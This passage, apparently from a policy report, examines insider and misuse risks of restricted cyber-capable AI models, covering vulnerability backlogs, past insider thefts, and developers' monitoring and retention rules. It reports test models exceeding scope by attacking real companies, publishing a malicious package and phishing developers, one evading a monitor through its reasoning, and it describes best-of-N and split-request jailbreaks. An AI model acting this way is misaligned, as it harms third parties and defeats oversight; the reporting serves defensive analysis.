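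The 10,000 severe flaws that Glasswing partners had reported by June were an early count. In October, Anthropic claimed that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities from April to July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 had received a high or critical rating by then, The Hacker News reports. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some of the partners answered its survey. All of these numbers count discoveries, and outsiders don't know how many of the flaws the partners have repaired.

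More is known about the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. People who find a flaw conventionally wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Patching a flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

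The gap has grown since then. On November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities across 680 projects, and 629 known patches. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's more detailed ledger. Some of the difference may come from maintainers who ship a fix without publishing an advisory. On either count, more than 85% of the reported flaws had no known patch.

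Many people can read a finding before the flaw is patched, and they don't need approved access to the model to do so. Staff at six independent security firms have helped Anthropic check its results. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

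A thief would probably get less than the totals suggest. By October 8, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 of the reports he received, and Infosecurity Magazine says that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. VulnCheck tracked 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic, and found evidence of use by attackers for only two.

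That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers published flaws, which defenders know about and can often patch. The thief would be after unpublished flaws, and an attack through one that defenders don't know about may also go unnoticed.

The findings that experts have already sorted are the most valuable part of the backlog. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. A thief with the sorted list would know which findings to start with and would not have to repeat the reviewers' work.

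Stolen findings lose value over time. The ledger had two entries marked as duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If so, a stolen finding may become useless sooner than the thief expects, but attackers may also be finding some of these flaws.

The main control is limiting who can read which findings. An engineer who repairs the login system doesn't need to see flaws in the payment system, and fewer people need the exploits than need the descriptions. Hurel and colleagues recommend data-loss prevention tools, which can block bulk copying, and secure environments for sensitive material. Faster patching also helps, since each repair that users install makes one finding nearly worthless. The organisation should also log who opens which finding. Because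 staff read findings as part of their jobs, a reviewer would have to look for someone who opens far more than usual, or who opens findings unrelated to their work.

Anthropic also publishes its own partial record, a ledger containing a hash for each finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of the details, which Anthropic withholds until the disclosure period ends. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but it lets anyone check later that the finding existed when Anthropic posted the hash. If attackers use a flaw that was already in the ledger, investigators have a reason to ask who had read the details, although the attackers might have found the flaw independently.

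In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. He has a point about Anthropic's claims, which outsiders can't check without data. But publishing details of unpatched flaws would give every attacker what an insider would otherwise have to steal.

### RUSI's matrix of access and threats

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each threat. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access meaningfully helps, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash marks combinations they consider not applicable.

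| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and responses | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
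| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. Weaponisation means using the model to cause real-world harm. The ratings, which the report calls indicative, draw on published research, known incidents and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project.

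A customer of a restricted security tool mainly has the access in the first row, plus whatever tools it connects to the model. A medium rating for weaponisation through queries seems reasonable for evaluators, since they often face a model that refuses. An approved security customer already has much of what a jailbreak would provide, so its rating should probably be higher.

The matrix also has no column for stealing details of flaws in other people's software. The closest column is evaluation results, which is rated high for accidental exposure but low for weaponisation. The low rating may suit results about the model under test, but it would be far too low for a list of working exploits against browsers and operating systems.

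The access persistence ratings apply better here. Connected tools have a high rating because a backdoor in one could give an attacker lasting access, and an approved organisation that builds its own agents would face the same risk.

### From 200 organisations to 100,000

A small risk per user can add up across many organisations. For illustration, if 200 organisations, roughly the number in Project Glasswing in June, each had 25 users, there would be 5,000 users in total. If each user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the tool in a given year, the expected number of cases that year would be 5,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5. If the users also acted independently, the chance of at least one case would be 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or 39%.

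With 100,000 organisations of 25 users each, there would be 2.5 million users and 250 expected cases a year. A year without a case would be practically impossible. A programme of that size is in line with the demand Anthropic expects, though many of the users would be individuals rather than members of 25-person teams.

The result depends heavily on the assumed probability. The 200 organisations would have a 5% chance of at least one case in a year if the probability were 1 in 100,000, and a 99% chance if it were 1 in 1,000.

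The independence assumption is wrong when one cause produces many cases. If a firm never reviews its sessions, all of its analysts have the same opportunity to misuse their access. A criminal group that learns to phish one login system can try it on every customer that uses the system. A faulty default in a popular agent tool could cause agents to act outside their scope at hundreds of firms in the same week.

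If misuse always came in groups of five cases, and the expected total for the 200 organisations stayed at 0.5 cases a year, the expected number of groups would be 0.1 a year. The chance of any misuse in a year would then fall from 39% to about 10%. For a small programme, assuming that cases are independent therefore overstates how often misuse happens and understates how many cases there are when it does.

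The calculation also gives every user the same probability. The first partners were mostly large companies with experienced security teams, and if later ones supervise their staff less well, 250 could be too low. The calculation also counts every case equally, whether it is an accidental overnight scan or the sale of several hundred confirmed exploits.

### Do open-weight models make insiders redundant?

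Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. If such models soon match the restricted ones, an insider gains only a short head start, so one might conclude that controlling insiders isn't worth much effort.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the length of that head start in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it used only a few. It had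 measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

The restricted models may be further ahead than this. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps it saw with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In a later test by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, the newer open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, The Decoder reports, which gives some support to that caution. Kimi K3 also helped to develop exploits without refusing. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, though not all of them would publish the weights.

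The objection is strong for simple attacks. An insider who wants to break into a badly maintained server may be able to do it cheaply with GLM-5.2, so the employer's restricted tool adds little. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $46 with that model, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

It works much less well for hardened targets such as browsers, where the stronger model matters most. It hardly applies to stolen findings, because a working exploit is useful on the day it is stolen, whatever models the public can download. Suppose a researcher uses GPT-6 Cyber to find and report a flaw on the day of the model's release, November 5. The maintainer's 90 days to patch it would end in early February. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, one that could find the same flaw would arrive between March and June. An insider who copied the report in November would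 have a working attack for up to three months, even if the maintainer patched on time and every user installed the patch immediately. If the maintainer missed the deadline, the insider would have it for longer. Each new restricted model creates the same opportunity again.

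## What has gone wrong so far?

Most of the publicly known failures of restricted AI access in 2026 began with a supplier. In April, a group that included a contractor's employee was found to be using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real companies during tests with one outside firm, and Google made a similar disclosure in September. The best records of deliberate theft by insiders come from older cases in government and the exploit trade.

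### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview regularly. According to The Next Web, the members belonged to a private Discord channel for people who gather information on unreleased AI models, and they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to VKTR, they reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

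One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with a guess about where Anthropic hosted the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the guess drew on leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. The reports point to weaknesses at two suppliers and don't suggest that any Glasswing partner let the group in.

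Anthropic confirmed to CBS News only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the environment of a third-party vendor, one of a small number that help it develop its models. It had found no breach beyond that environment, according to *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic did not name the vendor.

Fortune says the group did not use the model for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. The claim about attacks is hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic didn't address it in its statement to CBS News. Anthropic also didn't say whether it had cut the group off or changed what the vendor's staff could access.

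The contractor's employee was an insider of the developer, Anthropic, so even perfect admission checks on every Glasswing partner would not have prevented this problem. Anthropic's wording also suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the access from a journalist. If so, unauthorised people used one of the most closely restricted models in the world from its launch until a reporter asked about it.

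METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit (METR, 2026). The key only worked for public models, so the attackers did not gain access to models with reduced safeguards. METR treated the theft as a near miss and spent more on security afterwards.

### Tests that ended in real intrusions

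Irregular, an Israeli security company, builds simulated networks in which AI developers test their models before release. Developers switch off the usual security filters for these tests to measure a model's full ability. Irregular is therefore in much the same position as an organisation approved to use a model with reduced safeguards, because the developer supplies the capability and relies on someone else's controls to keep it away from real targets.

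The tests were capture-the-flag exercises against fictional companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both say the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but the test machines had it. Some models that couldn't reach the fictional target searched elsewhere and attacked real companies.

| Developer and model | What the model did | Publicly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | July 30 |
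| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | July 30 |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | July 30 |
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | September |
| OpenAI, model not named | Exploited a real website with the fictional target's name, then used credentials it found | August 4 |
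| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Breached a company and reportedly changed its internal systems | August 5 |
| Google, a version of Gemini | Guessed passwords at one company and used exposed credentials to enter two others | September 18 |

Some of these attacks, which were among the year's best-known intrusions, came from a test of insider risk and hit the same victim. Irregular had chosen a company name for the test that it believed was fictional but that matched a real domain, and models from several of its customers attacked that domain. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data from a production database.

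The Mythos 5 incident spread furthest. In the fictional environment, the model found instructions for new developers to install a package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to reach the company's database. Mythos 5 had not been targeting this company, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

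The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had a different cause. OpenAI's models escaped from the company's own test environment in July by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas in the Irregular tests the connection was already open. Reuters draws the same distinction in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), attributing the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors.

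### Who had checked the isolation?

A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by the company's partner, Irregular, had inadvertently given the model internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). OpenAI (2026) also blamed a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

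Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference in London that the company had not configured the tests' isolation controls as intended, and he blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular says developers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours.

The developers may not have been clear about what they wanted. An unnamed source told Axios that Irregular and the AI companies did not fully agree on testing procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about evaluations that normally have internet access (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The source's account fits Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding better than Meta's description of a partner's mistake.

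Irregular was therefore responsible for setting up the isolation, and the developers relied on it. None of the companies says that anyone tested the isolation before the runs began. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every internet path beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In the test with the matching name, the machine had a direct connection, so trying to load any outside web page would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

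An approved organisation could easily repeat this mistake. A manager might believe that the network rules confine the agent to the client's systems, say so in the agent's instructions, and never test the rules by trying to connect to anything else. Anthropic's instructions made the error worse, because a model told that it has no internet access has a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

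Irregular replied that the public disclosures all concern one issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario and which it had fixed before the first disclosure. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The same misconfiguration may have affected several scenarios, but then the problem was wider than one unlucky choice of name.

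Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, makes a similar criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He points out that several incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, and that Irregular gave no dates, did not name who was responsible for the corrections, and gave no criteria for others to verify them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he says.

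Irregular has also been slow to say how many customers were affected. In early August it declined to tell journalists whether there were any besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. When Google confirmed its case six weeks later, Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. It probably knew about Google's case when it declined to answer, although it may have been leaving Google to announce it.

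### How long the intrusions went unnoticed

Anthropic started its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs that had internet access, including the earliest intrusion, from January. Staff found these runs in August, about seven months after that intrusion, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic reports that it then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

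Irregular's best defence is that such cases are hard to find. It says that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking exercise. A penetration-testing firm has the same problem, because its logs are full of attacks that clients have ordered. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a firm with 1,000 agent runs a month would have about one such intrusion a year, among 12,000 runs that look much like it.

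However, staff can notice a connection to the wrong network without recognising a malicious command. AISI showed this in a test that started on July 25. It had deliberately enabled internet access so that agents could download tools. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI.

AISI identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test's scope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two. In one, it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. The Record reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities, inserted malicious code into a genuine software project and sent phishing emails to real developers. AISI told the outlet that its investigation found no harm and that it had notified the people and platforms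 affected.

AISI's agents did things at least as alarming as those in Irregular's tests, but AISI found out in three days rather than several months, possibly in part because it knew about the internet connection and so had a reason to watch the traffic. The test instructions were also imperfect. AISI listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

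### Were the models also at fault?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want). It has since partly withdrawn that judgement because it now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation.

Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning combined with recklessness. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less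 often.

None of Anthropic's four prompts had specified which systems were in scope, which is useful for approved organisations to know. A clear list of those systems would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but it might not have stopped Mythos 5. In a simulated version of the exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. For Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, the figure was about 30%. These newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the rate in real work could be much lower.

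The filters that Anthropic puts around Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked the three incidents from July. Approved organisations at the most permissive levels work without many of those filters, so they need their own network controls to block such incidents. Reading the model's reasoning cannot replace these controls. One of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

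Anthropic has since introduced live monitoring and hardened its test environments, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). Outside partners must now meet a set of requirements before running unreleased models without security filters. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation and stopping conditions with testers. Irregular has said it will document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers, check fictional names repeatedly and review more of the models' actions by hand.

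These are mostly the companies' own promises. The main outside examination is METR's, for which Anthropic agreed to open transcripts and let employees share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

### Has an employee deliberately misused approved access?

None of the incidents above involved an analyst at an approved organisation deliberately using a restricted model to attack a victim. The contractor's employee in the Mythos case comes closest, but the group involved reportedly attacked nobody. This doesn't show that such misuse is rare or that it hasn't happened.

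Some incidents may stay hidden because companies often have no duty to disclose them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the Hugging Face breach shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. When Gemini hacked three companies, Google didn't think the incidents warranted public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. The public learned of them about four months later from the Wall Street Journal. An employer that catches its own analyst misusing a restricted tool has even more reason to keep quiet, since it could lose its clients and its access to the tool.

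The victim may also be unable to tell whether an intruder used a restricted model, a public one or none, because the stolen passwords and strange connections look the same in each case. To find out, someone would have to match the attack to the developer's or the employer's records, and nobody would do that without already suspecting an insider.

The programmes are also young. OpenAI's pilot opened in February 2026. The best-documented theft from an exploit company went on for about three years, and one of the same length that began the day the pilot opened would continue until early 2029.

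### The manager who sold exploits

That theft took place at Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the American government and select allies. The thief, Peter Williams, was its general manager. Lawfare reports that he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. He had therefore presumably passed far stricter background checks than most security analysts.

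Williams stole eight exploit components from 2022 onwards and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government. He signed several written contracts that included further payments for supporting the tools after the sale. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker on the same day, CyberScoop reports.

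According to court filings, Williams had very broad access to the company's secure network and copied the files to a portable drive. In late 2024, Trenchant learned that one of its components had reached an outside broker, opened an internal investigation, and put Williams in charge of it. The controls had failed twice, first by letting one person copy the most valuable files without a second person's approval, and then by letting the same person supervise the investigation.

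Williams admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, about 27 times the $1.3 million he had to forfeit. The forfeiture equals roughly $160,000 for each of the eight exploit components. An analyst with access to a large set of AI findings could have far more exploits to sell. The price of each would probably fall if many such sellers appeared, but one sale could still be worth more than a year's salary.

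### Vault 7

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. In 2016 he copied a large part of the agency's collection, which WikiLeaks began to publish as "Vault 7" in March 2017. A jury convicted him in 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for espionage and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse material.

Schulte's managers had taken away some of his administrator rights after disputes at work, but he still reached the backups. A CIA task force reviewed the leak in October 2017 and found that staff shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and that old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The system also did not monitor user activity, so the agency discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later.

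The task force warned that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state that kept them secret. For a security company that supervises its staff less closely than the CIA, a year without known incidents is weak evidence that nothing was stolen.

### Ransomware responders and Pegasus

In December 2025, two American security professionals pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort companies with BlackCat ransomware. Ryan Goldberg had managed incident response at the security company Sygnia. Kevin Martin had worked for DigitalMint, where he negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. They and a third man attacked several US companies in 2023, and one victim paid them about $1.2 million. Prosecutors indicted Goldberg and Martin in October 2025, more than two years after the first attack.

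The attackers got the ransomware from BlackCat's operators in return for a fifth of the proceeds, so their employers' controls were not the main obstacle. They knew from their jobs how victims respond and how much they pay. The case is therefore weaker evidence that insiders will steal access from their employers than that people who defend companies for a living are sometimes willing to attack them.

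A case at NSO Group, the Israeli company that sells the phone spyware Pegasus, more closely resembles the misuse of a restricted AI tool. Motherboard reported in 2020 that an NSO employee had travelled to the United Arab Emirates to support a client and used the client's Pegasus system to target a woman he knew. The client received an alert that someone had logged in outside office hours, and NSO dismissed the employee. The account relies on unnamed former employees, and no court has tested it.

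If the report is accurate, the employee had the technical access he needed for his job, and nothing checked his choice of target before he used that access. But the system recorded the login and someone looked at the alert, which made his misuse much easier to discover than Williams's or Schulte's copying.

### Hosted models and copied exploits

Restricted AI models have one major advantage over the tools that Williams and Schulte stole, because the developer keeps the model on servers it controls or rents, and users send it requests. The developer can record each request and refuse later ones. By contrast, Williams's buyer could keep using or reselling the tools he had sent, and neither Trenchant nor the US government could disable them.

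The difference also affects what investigators can learn afterwards. The CIA's task force could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Anthropic had transcripts, so it could trace the three incidents it reported in July step by step and repeat parts of them under different conditions.

But the Mythos case shows that a record helps little if nobody reads it in time. Mythos Preview was also a hosted model, and the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Investigators also can't review transcripts that the developer never kept. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic now offers a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This could catch some misuse as it happens, but it leaves less to examine later.

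The advantage ends when the model's answer leaves the developer's servers. An exploit that an analyst has saved is as easy to copy as one of Trenchant's, and the developer can't delete it by closing the analyst's account. An approved organisation therefore has to guard the files its analysts save as well as their accounts.

Glasswing partners have a remedy for stolen exploits that Trenchant lacked. If a partner discovers that an employee has copied an exploit, it can ask the software's maker to fix that flaw first, and the stolen copy will stop working on every system that installs the patch. Partners are already supposed to report the flaws they find. An exploit company makes money from flaws that stay secret, so reporting a stolen one to the maker would destroy its own product.

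## How much can the developer see?

The developer of a hosted model sees the customer's requests and the model's responses, but little of the context that would show whether a request is legitimate. How much it can infer also depends on how long it keeps these records, which OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about for much of 2026.

### The same request with and without a contract

Suppose an analyst at the hypothetical security firm asks a model with reduced safeguards to get past the login page of a clinic's booking system and retrieve ten patient records as proof. The work is lawful if the clinic has signed a contract for a test that covers this system and allows the tester to open records. Without that contract, it is a crime in most countries, even though the request is worded the same way.

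The developer knows which account or API key sent the request, from which network address and when, and how heavily the account has used the model. If the analyst works through an agent, the developer also sees the tool calls (commands the model issues for the customer's software to run) and any results the software sends back. The developer could therefore see the clinic's web address, each failed attempt and probably the ten patient records.

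The developer can't see the contract. The analyst could paste in a letter from the clinic, but someone would have to ring the clinic to check whether the letter is genuine. Even working out who owns the target can be difficult, since many websites run on network addresses that belong to a cloud company.

The developer can't be sure from the account who is using the tool either. A shared API key identifies only the customer's project. A hardware key is better evidence, but it shows only that someone with the key logged in, and that person may since have left the desk.

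Nor can the developer follow a finished exploit once the analyst has saved it elsewhere.

The developer can sometimes recognise misuse from a prompt. An analyst might mention that the target is a former employer, or ask how to stop a system's owner from finding out who attacked it. A careful insider would leave such details out, so the developer is more likely to catch careless people this way.

### Misuse in pieces

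A filter that judges one request at a time is also weak against an attacker who divides the work among several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is ordinary for a security researcher, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

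Another method is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation independently had a 1% chance of working, 300 of them would give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300).

AI agents make it easier to split an attack across tasks and sessions. In September, Anthropic reported an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic has also seen criminals use credentials stolen from its business customers. A thief's individual requests can look just like the owner's, so the developer has to notice a change in the account's behaviour.

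The developer can do some of this detection without storing any prompts. OpenAI's guide to its data controls distinguishes customer content from metadata such as classifier results. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep prompts and responses after processing them, but its monitoring logs still contain the metadata. OpenAI could therefore still notice that one account had triggered a filter 299 times. But it could not use this metadata to connect Houze's two conversations if neither had triggered a filter.

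To connect requests made weeks apart, some system has to keep the text, and how long it keeps it matters. Suppose an analyst asks about a flaw on day 1, about remote access on day 20 and about avoiding a security product on day 45. Without retention, the automated checks treat these as three unrelated questions. With 30 days of retention, they can compare the first question with the second and the second with the third, but by day 45 the first is no longer stored. Anthropic argues that detection requires storage for a "meaningful period", but it does not claim that 30 days is the right number, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out. A patient attacker can wait longer between requests, though this slows the attack.

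Thirty days is also short for an investigation. Anthropic's staff were able to find the earliest intrusion from the Irregular tests about seven months after it happened because the company still had the transcripts from its own testing. Under a 30-day rule, a customer's transcripts of that age would normally have been deleted. The thefts at Trenchant and the CIA took even longer to discover.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

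Since June 9, Anthropic has required that customers' prompts to its strongest models, and the models' responses, be kept for at least 30 days on every platform. The rule first covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also lists the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both. The material is then deleted automatically unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Flagged content can be kept for up to two years under Anthropic's general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI around the start of September.

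Anthropic's employees cannot read customers' conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a log that records every such access and that reviewers cannot change or suppress. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get a record of who opened their data.

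Many customers disliked the rule. Anthropic had predicted this in an August risk report, where it also called retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests. On September 1 it offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 while it finished a replacement. The offer seems inconsistent with calling retention essential, but a reasonable explanation is that Fable's filters still apply to all traffic, with or without retention. The offer doesn't extend to Mythos, whose approved users work with fewer filters.

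### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), entered public beta on November 23. The customer must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but can do so in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that this applies to both Mythos and Fable. Software written by Anthropic then scans the stored data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

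When the software flags transcripts, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the transcripts' identifiers, but no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can send the Safety Case to the system it already uses for other alerts. Anthropic also gets an alert, but no access to the conversation. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) adds that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

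It is less clear how the team reads them. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Both accounts can be true if the team uses the identifiers to find its own copies of the conversations, or if Anthropic provides a way to open the flagged ones. In the first case, a firm that keeps no copies would know only that a conversation it can't read was flagged in a certain category.

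The period that the scanning covers is also unclear. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a "rolling window" of traffic without giving its length. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software does occasional 15-minute scans. This could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of activity. In the second case, the system would miss the analyst who spreads three questions over 45 days. On Anthropic's own platform, the arrangement covers requests through the main programming interface but does not automatically extend to data that other features store, such as uploaded files, batch jobs and sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts.

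Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so Anthropic's staff may still be able to review the data of a customer that stores it itself. The alerts go to the customer's security team, which may be the team that uses the restricted model. Trenchant put the man who stole from it in charge of investigating the thefts. If a Safety Case goes to the person it concerns, the alert that Anthropic gets becomes the main protection, but Anthropic can't check the answer it receives against the transcript.

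### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's default is similar to Anthropic's, although OpenAI presented its approach as the opposite. It also keeps monitoring logs of API traffic, including prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Unlike Anthropic, it still grants exceptions for its most capable models, and eligible API customers can apply for zero data retention.

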